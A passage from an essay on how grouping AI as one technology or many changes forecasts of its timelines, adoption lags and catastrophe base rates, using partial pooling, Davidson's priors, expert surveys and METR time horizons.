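*Multilevel linear models*, a chapter of a textbook by Andrew Gelman and Jennifer Hill, explains this partial pooling with measurements of radon, a radioactive gas, in 919 houses across 85 Minnesota counties. The county with the highest average, Lac Qui Parle, had only two measured houses. A single state average would hide the high-radon counties that the study was meant to find. But 85 separate averages exaggerate the differences, because counties with few measured houses get extreme averages by chance. Partial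 pooling moves the estimate for Lac Qui Parle most of the way to the state average and hardly changes the estimate for a county with a hundred measured houses.

### The formula

For one kind of AI, the partially pooled estimate is

estimate = w × (the kind's own average) + (1 − w) × (the common average)

where

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here n is the number of past technologies that closely resemble this kind of AI. The standard deviation σ (sigma) measures how much outcomes vary among technologies of the same kind, and the standard deviation τ (tau) measures how much the true averages vary between kinds. The weight w rises from near 0 toward 1 as the kinds differ more or as this kind has more precedents.

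Suppose one kind of AI has four close precedents, which took an average of 20 years to go from a first working version to wide use. Suppose also that the common average for all kinds is 45 years and σ is 20. Then σ²/n is 400/4, or 100.

| τ (years) | w | Estimated lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 45 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 32.5 |
| 30 | 0.9 | 22.5 |

When τ is zero, the forecaster is lumping. As τ grows, the estimate approaches 20 years, which is what splitting would give. The two sides therefore disagree about the value of τ, and they can argue about how much kinds of AI differ instead of whether AI "is" one technology. The value can vary with the outcome being forecast. If slow-moving organisations delay every kind of AI, τ may be small for adoption lags but could still be very large for deaths in the worst accident.

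Partial pooling also reduces the expected error, provided the forecaster knows τ and the common average. In the example, the expected squared error is 100 for splitting and τ² for lumping. If τ is 10, both are 100, and partial pooling lowers the error to 50. If τ is 30, the error is 900 for lumping and 90 for partial pooling, which is only slightly better than splitting.

A wrong guess about τ can make partial pooling worse than splitting. A forecaster who uses 30 when the true value is 10 has an expected squared error of 82, still better than splitting. One who uses 10 when the true value is 30 has an error of 250, worse than splitting. So in this example, guessing too high is safer.

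### Case-based decision theory

Economists have a related theory that does without groups. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995), in *Case-Based Decision Theory*, propose that people facing an unfamiliar choice score each option by how well it worked in similar situations. In symbols, the score of an option a is

U(a) = Σ s(p, q) × u(r)

The sum covers every past case in which someone chose a. Here p is the present problem, q is the past problem, s is the similarity between them, and u(r) is how good the result was. Gilboa and Schmeidler's *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions* offers this formula for situations in which people can't easily list the possible states of the world or their probabilities, which fairly describes a decision about advanced AI.

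But the theory is about choosing, so a forecaster can't use its sum directly. Ten precedents with a lag of 20 years each should not add up to a forecast of 200 years. Dividing the sum by the total similarity gives the similarity-weighted average from the table of seven technologies.

Partial pooling is a simple version of that average, with only two levels of similarity. Suppose the common average of 45 years comes from forty past technologies, including the four close precedents. Each close precedent then counts 11 times as much as each of the others if τ is 10, and 91 times as much if τ is 30. Anyone who finds τ too abstract can instead ask how many remote cases should count as much as one close case.

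### Choosing a class by model selection

The legal scholar Edward Cheng would keep the choice between classes but make it less arbitrary. In *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, Cheng (2009) imagines a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and must show that the spill doubled her risk. She compares herself with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer, which makes her risk before the spill look low. The defendant points out that she smokes. Both classes are plausible, so intuition doesn't help a jury much in choosing between them.

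Cheng argues that choosing a reference class is the same problem as choosing a statistical model. A class that is too broad hides real differences, while one that is too narrow treats chance variation as a real difference. Statisticians have criteria that balance fit against complexity, and a court could use one to compare the classes proposed by the two sides.

The best-known of these, the Akaike information criterion, penalises a model for each extra number it estimates. With two groups of n cases each, it favours separate averages only if the observed averages differ by more than 2σ/√n. If σ is 15 years and each group has two cases, this threshold is about 21 years. The earlier rule for when to stop splitting gave 15 years in the same example, but that threshold applied to the true difference. The two rules agree on average because chance tends to make an observed difference larger than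 the true one.

In Cheng's method, a court only has to decide which of the proposed classes is better. Cheng does not claim that anyone can find the best possible class. Forecasters could use the method to compare a lumper's classes with a splitter's if they had enough past cases and proposed the classes before looking at the outcomes. *Simplicity and the sub-family problem for model selection* argues that such model selection criteria can't correct for overfitting when analysts build their models after seeing the data, or consider too many models without good reason. Proposing classes before knowing the outcomes is hard with past technologies, because everyone who groups them already knows how electricity, for example, turned out.

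Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, replies that it is simpler to find the attributes that correlate with the outcome and use the class of cases that share all of them. When that class is too small, the analyst has to combine wider ones, and Franklin says how to do this is an unsolved problem. Partial pooling has the same problem. A language model that advises a military commander is both a language model and a military system, and the formula doesn't determine which group's average the forecaster should move the estimate toward.

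Franklin also describes smoothing, which takes a weighted average of nearby cases. Analysts tune it by predicting each case from the others, much as Gilboa and colleagues tune their attribute weights. Smoothing is closer to partial pooling than to Cheng's proposal because analysts don't have to choose one class.

### Investors and films

Businesses make forecasts whose results arrive soon enough to check. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, report two studies of how people use past cases. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Michael Mauboussin*, an extract from that investment writer's *The Base Rate Book*, describes the four methods they distinguish:

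| | A few cases from memory | A large, unbiased set of cases |
|---|---|---|
| **No weighting by similarity** | Single analogy | Reference class forecasting |
| **Similar cases count for more** | Case-based decision theory | Similarity-based forecasting |

Lovallo and colleagues favour similarity-based forecasting, which keeps the large set but gives more weight to the cases most like the new one.

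In the first study, private-equity investors described a current deal, including the steps needed for success, and estimated its rate of return. They then recalled two similar past deals, compared their quality with that of the current deal, and recorded their returns. On average, the investors expected almost 30% from the current deal, compared with about 20% for the past ones. None expected the current deal to do worse than those they had recalled. When the investors could revise their forecasts, more than 80% of those who had forecast a higher return than their past deals lowered the forecast. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes a similar exercise in which the median expected return was about 50%, more than double that of the most similar investments.

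Lovallo and colleagues conclude that a reference class works better than a few familiar analogies. The investors' revisions show only that they knew of relevant cases they hadn't used. The revised forecasts were lower, which doesn't guarantee that they were more accurate, but they probably were, because investors are often too optimistic.

*Deciding How to Decide* (Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke, 2013) describes a study that compared revenue forecasts for 19 wide-release films with their actual revenues. Ordinary moviegoers read a short summary of each film, covering the plot, the stars and other features, and rated how similar it was to earlier films. The forecast for each film was the average revenue of the earlier films, weighted by those ratings. On average, these forecasts were twice as accurate as forecasts based on expert opinion and standard regression. They were especially good at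 identifying films that would earn little.

In McKinsey's podcast *How to take the 'outside view'*, Lovallo says the reference class had 40 films, selected by genre, actors and story line. Adding the similarity ratings to the usual regression variables, such as budget, reduced the average error to 25%. A studio head told him that the studio's own forecasts, based on one or at most two comparable films, were off by 100%.

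The contrast between 25% and 100% probably exaggerates the gain. The studio head was guessing, and the example was a film expected to earn $100 million that earned $50 million or $150 million, which is a miss of 50%. Lovallo also calls the 25% a "residual" error, a term that usually describes how well a model fits the data used to build it. "Twice as accurate" is the safer figure, though it comes from only 19 films.

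Other researchers have found smaller gains with similar methods. Eliashberg, Hui and Zhang (2014), in *Assessing Box Office Performance Using Movie Scripts*, measured the similarity of scripts and reduced the mean squared error by 29%, so the typical error fell by about 16%. Easton, Kapons and colleagues, in *Forecasting Earnings Using k-Nearest Neighbors*, matched companies with others that had similar earnings histories. Their forecasts beat popular regression models and more complicated versions of their own method.

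All of this supports giving similar cases more weight without discarding the rest, but films are a much easier test than technologies. Hollywood releases many films a year, and Lovallo says comparable ones were easy to collect. Each film is plainly one case, with a release date and a revenue figure that arrives within months. Moviegoers also know what makes two films alike. Few people could say how much a language model resembles industrial chemistry, and those who expect AI to transform the economy may rate it as similar to electricity because of that expectation.

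Courtney and colleagues nevertheless recommend case-based methods most strongly where decision-makers don't understand what causes success. For example, they suggest that McDonald's look at tobacco, gambling and firearms companies when deciding how to respond to public concern about obesity. This problem is much more like forecasting AI than the film study is, but they don't test how accurate case-based methods are for it.

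### Four kinds are too few to estimate τ

The radon study used 85 counties to estimate how much counties differ, but a forecaster with four kinds of AI has only four averages from which to estimate how much the kinds differ. Suppose the precedents for each kind took 20, 35, 55 and 70 years on average, again with four precedents each and a σ of 20. The best single estimate of τ is about 20 years, but a standard 95% interval runs from 7 to 81. For the kind with a 20-year average, those limits give forecasts of 36 and 20 years, which span most of the range between the lumped and split forecasts.

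Superintelligence has no close precedents, so a realistic table would have only three averages. Without the 70-year kind, the interval for τ runs from zero to 110 years, which is consistent with both complete lumping and differences of more than a century.

With so little data, the result depends mostly on the *prior*, which is what the forecaster assumes about τ before looking at the cases. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, shows this with data on coaching for the SAT, an American college entrance exam, at eight schools. A flat prior, which treats all values of τ as equally likely, worked well with all eight schools, but a prior that others had proposed as neutral pushed τ close to zero. With only three schools, the flat prior allowed unrealistically large values, so Gelman used one that made values far above 50 points unlikely. He recommends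 the flat prior unless the number of groups is low, "below 5, say", which rules it out for four kinds of AI.

Overestimating τ moves the forecast toward splitting, so a forecaster who uses a flat prior with four kinds will tend to favor splitting without evidence for it. *Multilevel linear models* points out that the result should still be no worse than separate estimates, but partial pooling was supposed to be better than them.

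A forecaster could instead estimate τ from history, by measuring how much adoption lags varied among the uses of steam, electricity and computing. Gelman suggests something similar for statistical models with several sets of groups, where each set's τ helps to estimate the others. This could help with AI, but only if the historical records separate those uses, and Comin and Hobijn's do not for electricity, which has a single row.

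### Naming the kinds

Partial pooling reduces the effect of the boundaries between kinds of AI, but someone still has to draw them. Suppose the kind with the 20-year average is language models, and a forecaster adds chatbots and coding assistants as two more kinds with the same precedents. The common average of the kinds falls from 45 years to 36.7. If τ is re-estimated each time, the forecast for language models falls only from 25.2 years to 23.7. Duplicate labels had a much larger effect on the nearest neighbour, which switched from chemistry to the internet.

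The labels matter far more for a kind with no precedents, such as superintelligence. Its w is zero, so its forecast is the common average, and two redundant labels bring that forecast forward by more than eight years. A larger τ widens the uncertainty around the forecast but does not move the forecast.

The formula also assumes that superintelligence is one more draw from the same population as the other kinds, much as the radon model treats a county that nobody has measured. People who want a separate row for superintelligence reject that assumption, and partial pooling can't settle their objection because it depends on the assumption.

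### Reporting several answers

Defenders of partial pooling can accept that four kinds don't determine τ and report the forecast for several values of τ and several groupings. For language models in the invented example, the results would be:

| τ (years) | Four kinds | Six kinds, two of them duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0 | 36.7 |
| 10 | 32.5 | 28.3 |
| 30 | 22.5 | 21.7 |

The grouping changes the forecast by more than eight years when τ is zero and by less than one year when τ is 30. So two forecasters who both think that kinds of AI differ greatly have little reason to argue about how to group them, at least when forecasting a kind that has precedents of its own.

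A forecaster can still mislead by choosing which rows and columns to print, and a table of six numbers is less convenient than a single forecast. But many decisions don't need one. Someone planning for wide use within fifty years can go ahead whichever number in the table is right. They would have to form a view about τ if their plan depended on wide use within thirty years.

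## What the choice does to timelines

A forecast of when AI will arrive needs a start date and a definition of arrival. A forecaster who treats AI as one technology might count from 1956 and define arrival as machines that can do every job, while one who treats it as many can set a separate start and endpoint for each kind. The choice makes little difference if all kinds of AI improve together, because progress in one is then a good guide to progress in the others. But if they improve at different speeds, a single date for "AI" will be too late for some kinds and too early for others.

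### When to start counting

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, built a simple model that shows how much the start date matters. He estimated the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2036, which he defined as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He considered mainly how long and how hard researchers had tried without success, and deliberately ignored how capable AI systems already were. In the basic version, each calendar year is a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI, as Epoch AI explains in a guide to the model.

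The forecaster first chooses f, the chance of success in the first year of trying. Every failed year is then evidence that the goal is hard, and lowers the estimate for the next one. In the version Davidson mostly uses, the chance of success in the coming year, after n failed years, is

1 / (1/f + n)

and the chance of success at some point in the next ten years is

10 / (1/f − 1 + n + 10)

The term 1/f − 1 works like a stock of imaginary failures that the forecaster starts with, 49 of them if f is 1/50 and 299 if f is 1/300. At the end of 2026, the real failures number 70 if the count starts with the Dartmouth workshop, 14 if it starts with the deep learning wave, and 4 if it starts when the public met chatbots. The ten-year chances are:

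| First-year chance f | From 1956 | From 2012 | From 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 7.8% | 13.7% | 15.9% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 8.1% | 8.8% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Counting from 2012 instead of 1956 removes 56 failed years. If f is 1/50, those years outnumber the imaginary failures, and removing them raises the estimate by about three quarters, compared with less than a fifth if f is 1/300. Someone who expected the goal to take centuries learns little from 70 years of failure, so their estimate changes little with how many of those years they count.

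Davidson wants the start date to be a point before which failures are almost no evidence about later success. To count from 2012, a forecaster therefore has to argue that the failures of earlier AI research are almost no evidence about deep learning. This splitter's claim is fairly convincing for programs that followed hand-written rules, but less so for neural networks, which researchers had been building since the 1950s. Deep learning's later success is not a good reason to choose 2012 either, since that would be choosing a class by its outcome. Davidson's own late start date is 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable. He also tried 5000 BC, on the argument that people have always wanted to automate their work.

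A forecaster who can't decide between two start dates can use both. Davidson recommends giving each version of the model an initial weight, then lowering the weight of any version that gave the failures so far a low probability. Suppose f is 1/50 and the 1956 and 2012 versions start with equal weight. The 1956 version gave a 59% chance of AGI by the end of 2026, and the 2012 version gave 22%. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, the weight on the 2012 version rises from 50% to 65%, and the combined chance of AGI in the following ten years is 11.6%.

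### How the reference class sets f

Davidson chose f by looking at four reference classes:

| Reference class | First-year chance it suggests |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic) |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 |
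| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 |

Davidson thinks the first class is the most relevant. It includes 11 past achievements that took a median of 75 years, but he also gives a cautious figure because all of them were successes. An f of 1/50 means an even chance of success within about 50 years, and an f of 1/300 means a 25% chance within a century. The conjectures have the best data, but he doubts that proving one is much like building AGI. He calls all four arguments fairly weak, prefers values between 1/1000 and 1/100, and would pick about 1/300 if he had to name one.

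The choice of unit affects f as well as n. The limit of 1/130 assumes that only two past developments transformed work and society as much as AGI might. If a forecaster counted all sixteen general-purpose technologies that Baily and colleagues list, the limit would rise about eightfold, to roughly 1/16. Davidson's coarse list is probably better here because few of the sixteen changed work that much, but his estimate depends on that choice of list.

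Splitting also tends to raise f, because a narrow goal is easier than a broad one. Building a car that can drive itself anywhere is ambitious, but easier than building a machine that can do all cognitive work. If its f were 1/20, moving the start from 1956 to 2012 would raise the ten-year chance from 10% to 23%. A splitter therefore has to be more careful about start dates than someone who forecasts AGI as a single goal.

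Forecasters also have to choose what counts as one trial. With his central values, Davidson's estimate for 2036 was 4% when a trial was a calendar year, 8% when it was a fixed percentage increase in total research effort, and 15% when it was a fixed percentage increase in the computing power used for the largest systems. The last two are higher because he expected research and computing to grow quickly. Using them also means deciding whose research to include. A lumper would count engineers who improve film recommendations, while a splitter might count only people working on general-purpose models.

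### One goal or several

AGI itself can be treated as one goal or several. Davidson points out that it requires human-level vision, language, planning and other abilities, and that a model with a single goal is accurate only if progress on these is highly correlated. Suppose there are four such abilities, each with an f of 1/50 and a start in 1956. The model gives each one a 59% chance of reaching human level within 70 years. The chance that all four do so is also 59% if they always advance together, but only about 12% (0.59⁴) if they are independent.

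When Davidson split AGI into independent parts, his estimate for 2036 went up. With an f of 1/300, it was 4.2% for one goal, 5.4% for two parts and 6.9% for a hundred. He kept the chance of AGI within the first century the same in each case, and a project with many parts is unlikely to finish early, so more of that chance falls in later decades. He also assumed only that at least one part was still missing in 2020. A forecaster who knows which parts are missing can do better by forecasting each one directly and using the latest of those dates for AGI.

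Davidson accepts that his model leaves out how close AI is to the goal and how fast it is getting there, which many people consider the most important evidence. His 2021 figures are therefore most useful for seeing how the start date affects the estimates, not as a current forecast.

### Every task or every occupation

The description of the endpoint can change a forecast even more than the start date. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. They asked some when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks but only in 2116 for occupations, although the answers should have been close because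 occupations consist largely of tasks.

The same gap had appeared twice before. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey in the series, in which respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that all occupations could be automated within 122 years.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
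| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

These predicted dates are outdated, because even the latest respondents answered three years ago, before most of the progress described below. But the gap appeared in all three surveys, so it is unlikely to be chance. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes it. They suggest that respondents may have considered physical work only when asked about occupations, or may have ignored the instruction to set adoption aside. Also, only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

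Before the question about occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last that machines could take over. Psychologists have found that such lists change people's estimates. In 1994, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported that students put the chance that a randomly chosen death was from natural causes at 58% on average. When other students judged heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" separately, their averages added up to 73%. Naming the parts of a broad possibility, which Tversky and Koehler called "unpacking", reminds people of ways it could happen and makes it seem more likely.

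In the survey, the broad possibility is that some occupation still needs people. A respondent who has just thought about surgeons and picked a job that is even harder to automate will find that possibility more likely and so give a later date for full automation. The word "task" brings no particular hard case to mind. This explanation fits the direction of the gap, but the published answers don't show how many of the 69 years it accounts for. A better test would ask about occupations with and without the list.

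In 2005, Craig Fox and Robert Clemen described a related bias, which they called partition dependence. When people divide probability among a set of categories, they tend to start by giving each the same amount and then adjust too little. The bias was weaker among people who knew the subject well, but even experts in decision analysis showed it. Suppose a questionnaire asks which technology will change the economy most by 2050, and offers AI, biotechnology and new sources of energy. Equal shares would give AI one third. If the questionnaire replaces AI with language models, robots and self-driving vehicles, equal shares would give those three 60% in total, without any new evidence. Anyone who asks experts to forecast AI should therefore divide it in more than one way and report how much the answers change.

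The survey also suggests that people don't build their forecast for AI as a whole from forecasts for its parts. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast dates for 32 specific tasks moved earlier by one year on average, while the date when AI could do every task moved earlier by 13 years and the date when it could automate every occupation by 48. These shifts did not have to match, because the date for the whole depends on the hardest tasks, but differences this large suggest that people draw on different beliefs when asked about AI as a whole than when asked about specific tasks.

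Even the form of the answer affected the forecasts. Some respondents estimated the chance that machines would do every task by given years, while others estimated the years by which that chance would reach given levels. The date with even odds was 34 years away for the first group and 17 years away for the second. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

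### How fast different abilities improve

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures abilities by their *time horizon*. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. For a model with horizon h and a task that takes a person time t, METR's basic formula is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

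where β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A typical value on METR's own tasks is 0.6. A model with a two-hour horizon would then have a 65% chance on a one-hour task and a 35% chance on a four-hour task.

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared nine sets of existing tests and some data on Tesla's self-driving software:

| Domain | Level | Doubling time |
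|---|---|---|
| Software and reasoning, including mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use, such as clicking through web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | On a different scale, based on driving between failures | About 20 months |

In computer use, the models' time horizons were much shorter but grew at a similar rate. A domain with a horizon 50 times shorter needs between five and six doublings to reach software's current level. At four months per doubling, that takes just under two years, which matches METR's estimate of how far computer use lags behind. A lumper can account for such a domain by adding a fixed delay to the forecast. Part of the gap may be due to poor tools, since many failures on one computer-use test came from inaccurate mouse clicks.

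Self-driving is harder to group with the rest. If both trends continued for five years, the software horizon, which doubles every four months, would grow about 33,000-fold, while the self-driving horizon, which doubles every 20 months, would grow eightfold. Self-driving can't be treated as software with a fixed delay, because the gap widens every year. A forecaster who used the software trend, or an average of the two, to predict when self-driving will arrive would be badly wrong.

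METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, which supports treating AI as one technology when making the general claim that it is improving quickly. But METR's tests came mostly from fields that AI is already good at, and researchers may design benchmarks where they expect progress. The comparison included almost nothing about management or nursing, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States. METR points out that the date at which AI could automate the whole economy probably depends on the last skills to improve, and METR had the least data on those skills.

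METR has since had to find harder tasks. Its earlier tasks, mostly in software, could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR published its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

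METR's new tasks also revealed a different division, between work a computer can check and work it can't. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff, who considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers can train a model on millions of coding and mathematics problems because a computer can check the answers, but nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice.

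This gives a reason to expect different rates of progress, but it doesn't support the usual list of separate technologies. The same language model may write code, which is easy to check, and choose research projects, which is not. A forecaster who splits AI by product would group these tasks together, while one who splits it by how easily a computer can check the result would separate them. The second division is probably better for forecasting timelines.

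A similar gap exists between tests and ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with those that OpenAI and Google reported for research inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a constant gap of that size would mean a delay of about a year and a half. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, which suggests that the horizons are also growing at different rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the source of one of the internal figures, also describes coding agents' performance as uneven.

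Forecasters should rely more on the growth rates in these comparisons than on the exact levels. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is still too small to explain a 40-fold or larger gap between software and computer use.

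### Is there one general ability?

The best evidence for treating AI as one technology comes from studies of how models' test scores vary together. Researchers give many models the same tests and use factor analysis, a statistical method, to look for a few hidden abilities, called factors, behind the scores. If models that do well on one test tend to do well on all of them, a single factor will explain most of the differences in scores.

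Most of these studies find that a single factor explains most of the variation in models' test scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) compared 19 models on five tests, and one component explained 90% of the variation. The figure was 75% in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which covered 156 models and ten tests. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts it at almost 70% and finds up to two smaller factors.

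*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined this question most directly. Its main analysis used 96 versions of advanced models that had scores on all twelve tests, four of them meant to represent paid work. One component explained 79% of the variation in scores, and the work tests did not form a separate factor. So a forecaster has little reason to give "office work" and "academic knowledge" separate rows when the same general-purpose models do both.

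Newer models tend to score higher on everything, which partly explains the strong general factor. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in Zhu's main factor. After Zhu removed the effect of date, that factor's share of the variation common to the tests fell from 74.5% to about 60%. A forecaster wants to know whether abilities rise together over time, so the shared trend is evidence for treating AI as one technology, though someone comparing models might want to remove it.

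But abilities can rise together at different speeds. Suppose each year's best model has a software horizon eight times as long as the previous year's, but a driving horizon only one and a half times as long. Measured in doublings, the two would be perfectly correlated, and one factor would explain all of the variation, yet the gap between them would grow every year. Factor analysis puts all the tests on a common scale before comparing them, which removes the difference in speed. The studies therefore support using progress in one ability as a sign of progress in another, but they don't justify forecasting the same date for both.

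The number of factors also depends on which tests and models the researchers include. *CogBattery* (2026), which used tasks from human psychology, found two dimensions, and the larger explained only 39% of the variation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study of 29 models that found three abilities, and Zhu cites one that found eight across 44 tests. Even in the study with the 90% result, scores on one coding test and one hard test of general knowledge were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.04). Zhu and the study of 156 models both took their scores from the company Artificial Analysis, so their similar results are not fully independent.

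Zhu's second test gave some support for splitting. It predicted scores on each benchmark from the others, once with a single general factor and once with three factors. With the statistical methods that predicted best, three factors reduced the error on the work tests by about 4% of the variance in scores. With another family of methods, the single factor did better. The gain is small enough that a forecaster with little data could reasonably ignore it.

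Vision may still need a separate row. Zhu excluded the only test with images from the main analysis because too few models had scores on it. The general factor may therefore look stronger than it would if more of the tests used images. Robots and self-driving cars depend on vision, so high scores in mathematics or coding are weaker evidence about them than about office work.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities. A forecaster can use the index to predict which model will do best, but this result suggests that predicting when any model will be good enough requires evidence from the work itself.

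All of these studies compare language models with one another. They support using one row for the abilities of general-purpose models, with separate delays for weak areas such as computer use. None of them included recommender systems or autonomous weapons, so they don't show that those systems improve at the same pace.

### From invention to wide use

A capable system still has to spread before it can change the economy. In 2010, Comin and Hobijn used records of 15 technologies in 166 countries to estimate how long after a technology's invention countries adopted it. The average lag was 45 years. It was more than a century for steam and motor ships but less than a decade for the internet, and newer technologies generally spread faster.

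Adding the average lag to three possible start dates for AI gives very different results:

| Unit | Start | Start plus 45 years |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a field | 1956 | 2001 |
| Deep learning | 2012 | 2057 |
| Public chatbots | 2022 | 2067 |

The survey of American users that Baily and colleagues cite shows that the date for chatbots is already wrong. Chatbots spread quickly because they run on phones and networks that people already had, so the internet's lag is a much better guide for them than the average for all technologies. Self-driving cars are less like the internet, since each one is an expensive machine that needs permission to use public roads. For these two products, the evidence on adoption clearly favours splitting AI into separate technologies.

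The choice of unit also affects how AI would appear in a table used to forecast later technologies. If AI is one case that began in 1956, it took more than sixty years to reach the general public, which is slower than the average technology. If the case is chatbots and they began in 2022, they are among the fastest on record. But chatbots could also be dated from 1966, when Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. Counting from then, they took 56 years to become popular.

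Much of that delay was spent waiting for a version that worked well, rather than persuading people to use it. A lag measured from the first crude version already includes years of improvement, so a forecaster who adds all of it to the expected date of a capable system may count those years twice. A forecast that starts from the first version good enough for ordinary users needs a shorter lag, measured from the same stage of the older technologies.

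Comin and Hobijn's lag also ends when a country starts to use a technology, not when most people rely on it. Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poorer countries had been catching up in how soon they adopted new technologies but falling further behind in how intensively they used them. A similar gap between adopting a technology and using it intensively could appear within a country, where millions of workers may ask a chatbot the occasional question long before their employers redesign jobs around it.

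Lumping is more reasonable for that second stage, because the organisational delays that Kapoor and Narayanan describe can slow any kind of AI. The same language model can therefore have two adoption lags, a short one for answering questions on a phone and a much longer one for running a hospital's admissions. A forecaster who wants to know when AI will change the economy should use the longer lag, even though the model is already widely used.

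## What the choice does to catastrophe base rates

A forecaster who splits AI into several technologies can give each its own arrival date, but has to combine their probabilities of catastrophe, because a disaster caused by any one of them would be a disaster caused by AI. The combined probability depends on whether the different kinds of AI fail together and whether the forecaster counts AI and past technologies in the same units. Mismatched units can change the answer about fiftyfold.

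### Freitas-Groff's estimates

As far as Freitas-Groff knew in 2023, nobody had collected reference classes for an AI catastrophe before he did. He calls the result rough and non-academic, though Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, gave it a second prize of $37,500 in its AI Worldviews Contest that year. He wanted a starting point for the chance that superhuman AGI causes human extinction by 2070, which readers could then raise or lower for reasons specific to AI. For each class, he looked for the frequency of extinction or of something that might stand in for it:

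| Reference class | What he counted | Average chance over fifty years |
|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | Other species that died out | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions | Human extinctions (none so far) | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Serious defects in cars, drugs and meat | 2.3% |
| Existing AI systems | Deaths in AI incidents, extrapolated to eight billion | 0.07% |
| Other extinction threats | Estimates for asteroids, germ warfare, supernovas and so on | 0.005% |

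He uses a sixth class, governments and corporations, only to estimate how much of humanity's resources AI might come to control.

Some of these outcomes, such as car recalls, are very different from extinction, and the figure for existing AI comes from extrapolating a handful of fatal accidents to the death of everyone alive. Freitas-Groff therefore gives the most weight to species, then to other extinction threats, and far less to the rest.

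His range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 comes from different ways of combining and interpreting these classes. The result also depends on the type of average. His ordinary weighted mean is about 4%, while the geometric mean, which very low estimates pull down much further, is about 0.03%. He concludes that history gives some reason for concern, even without speculation about how AI will behave, but that most of the classes don't support a probability of extinction above 50%. His range for the share of human resources that AI might control is much higher, from 5% to 60%.

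In most of these estimates, the arrival of superhuman AI is a single case. Freitas-Groff then has to decide what counts as a single case in the past.

### Ten categories or ninety inventions

For the class of threatening inventions, Freitas-Groff went through Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and picked those for which he could imagine a story that ended in something like extinction. None of them caused it. A plain frequency would then be zero, which is too confident, so he used a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior. This works as if the record contained one extra case, half of it an extinction and half a survival. After N inventions without an extinction, the chance that the next one causes it is

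0.5 / (N + 1) = 1 / (2 + 2N)

He counted N in two ways. When he grouped the inventions into fairly distinct categories, there were about 10, and the chance of extinction within ten years of the next one was 4.5%. When he counted every invention separately, there were about 91, and the chance was 0.5%. Both estimates use the same history, but the first is more than eight times the second.

The estimates differ because 4.5% is the risk from a new category of invention and 0.5% is the risk from one new invention. A category contains several inventions, so it should be riskier. To compare the two properly, a forecaster who divides the past into ten categories of nine inventions each (N = 90) should also count AI as nine inventions.

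The first of the nine has a 1 in 182 chance of causing extinction. If it turns out to be harmless, N rises to 91 and the chance for the second falls to 1 in 184, and so on up to the ninth. The chance that at least one of them causes extinction is

1 − (181/182 × 183/184 × … × 197/198) = 4.6%

That is almost the same as the 4.5% for AI as one category. The forecaster gets a very different answer only by using one unit for AI and another for the past:

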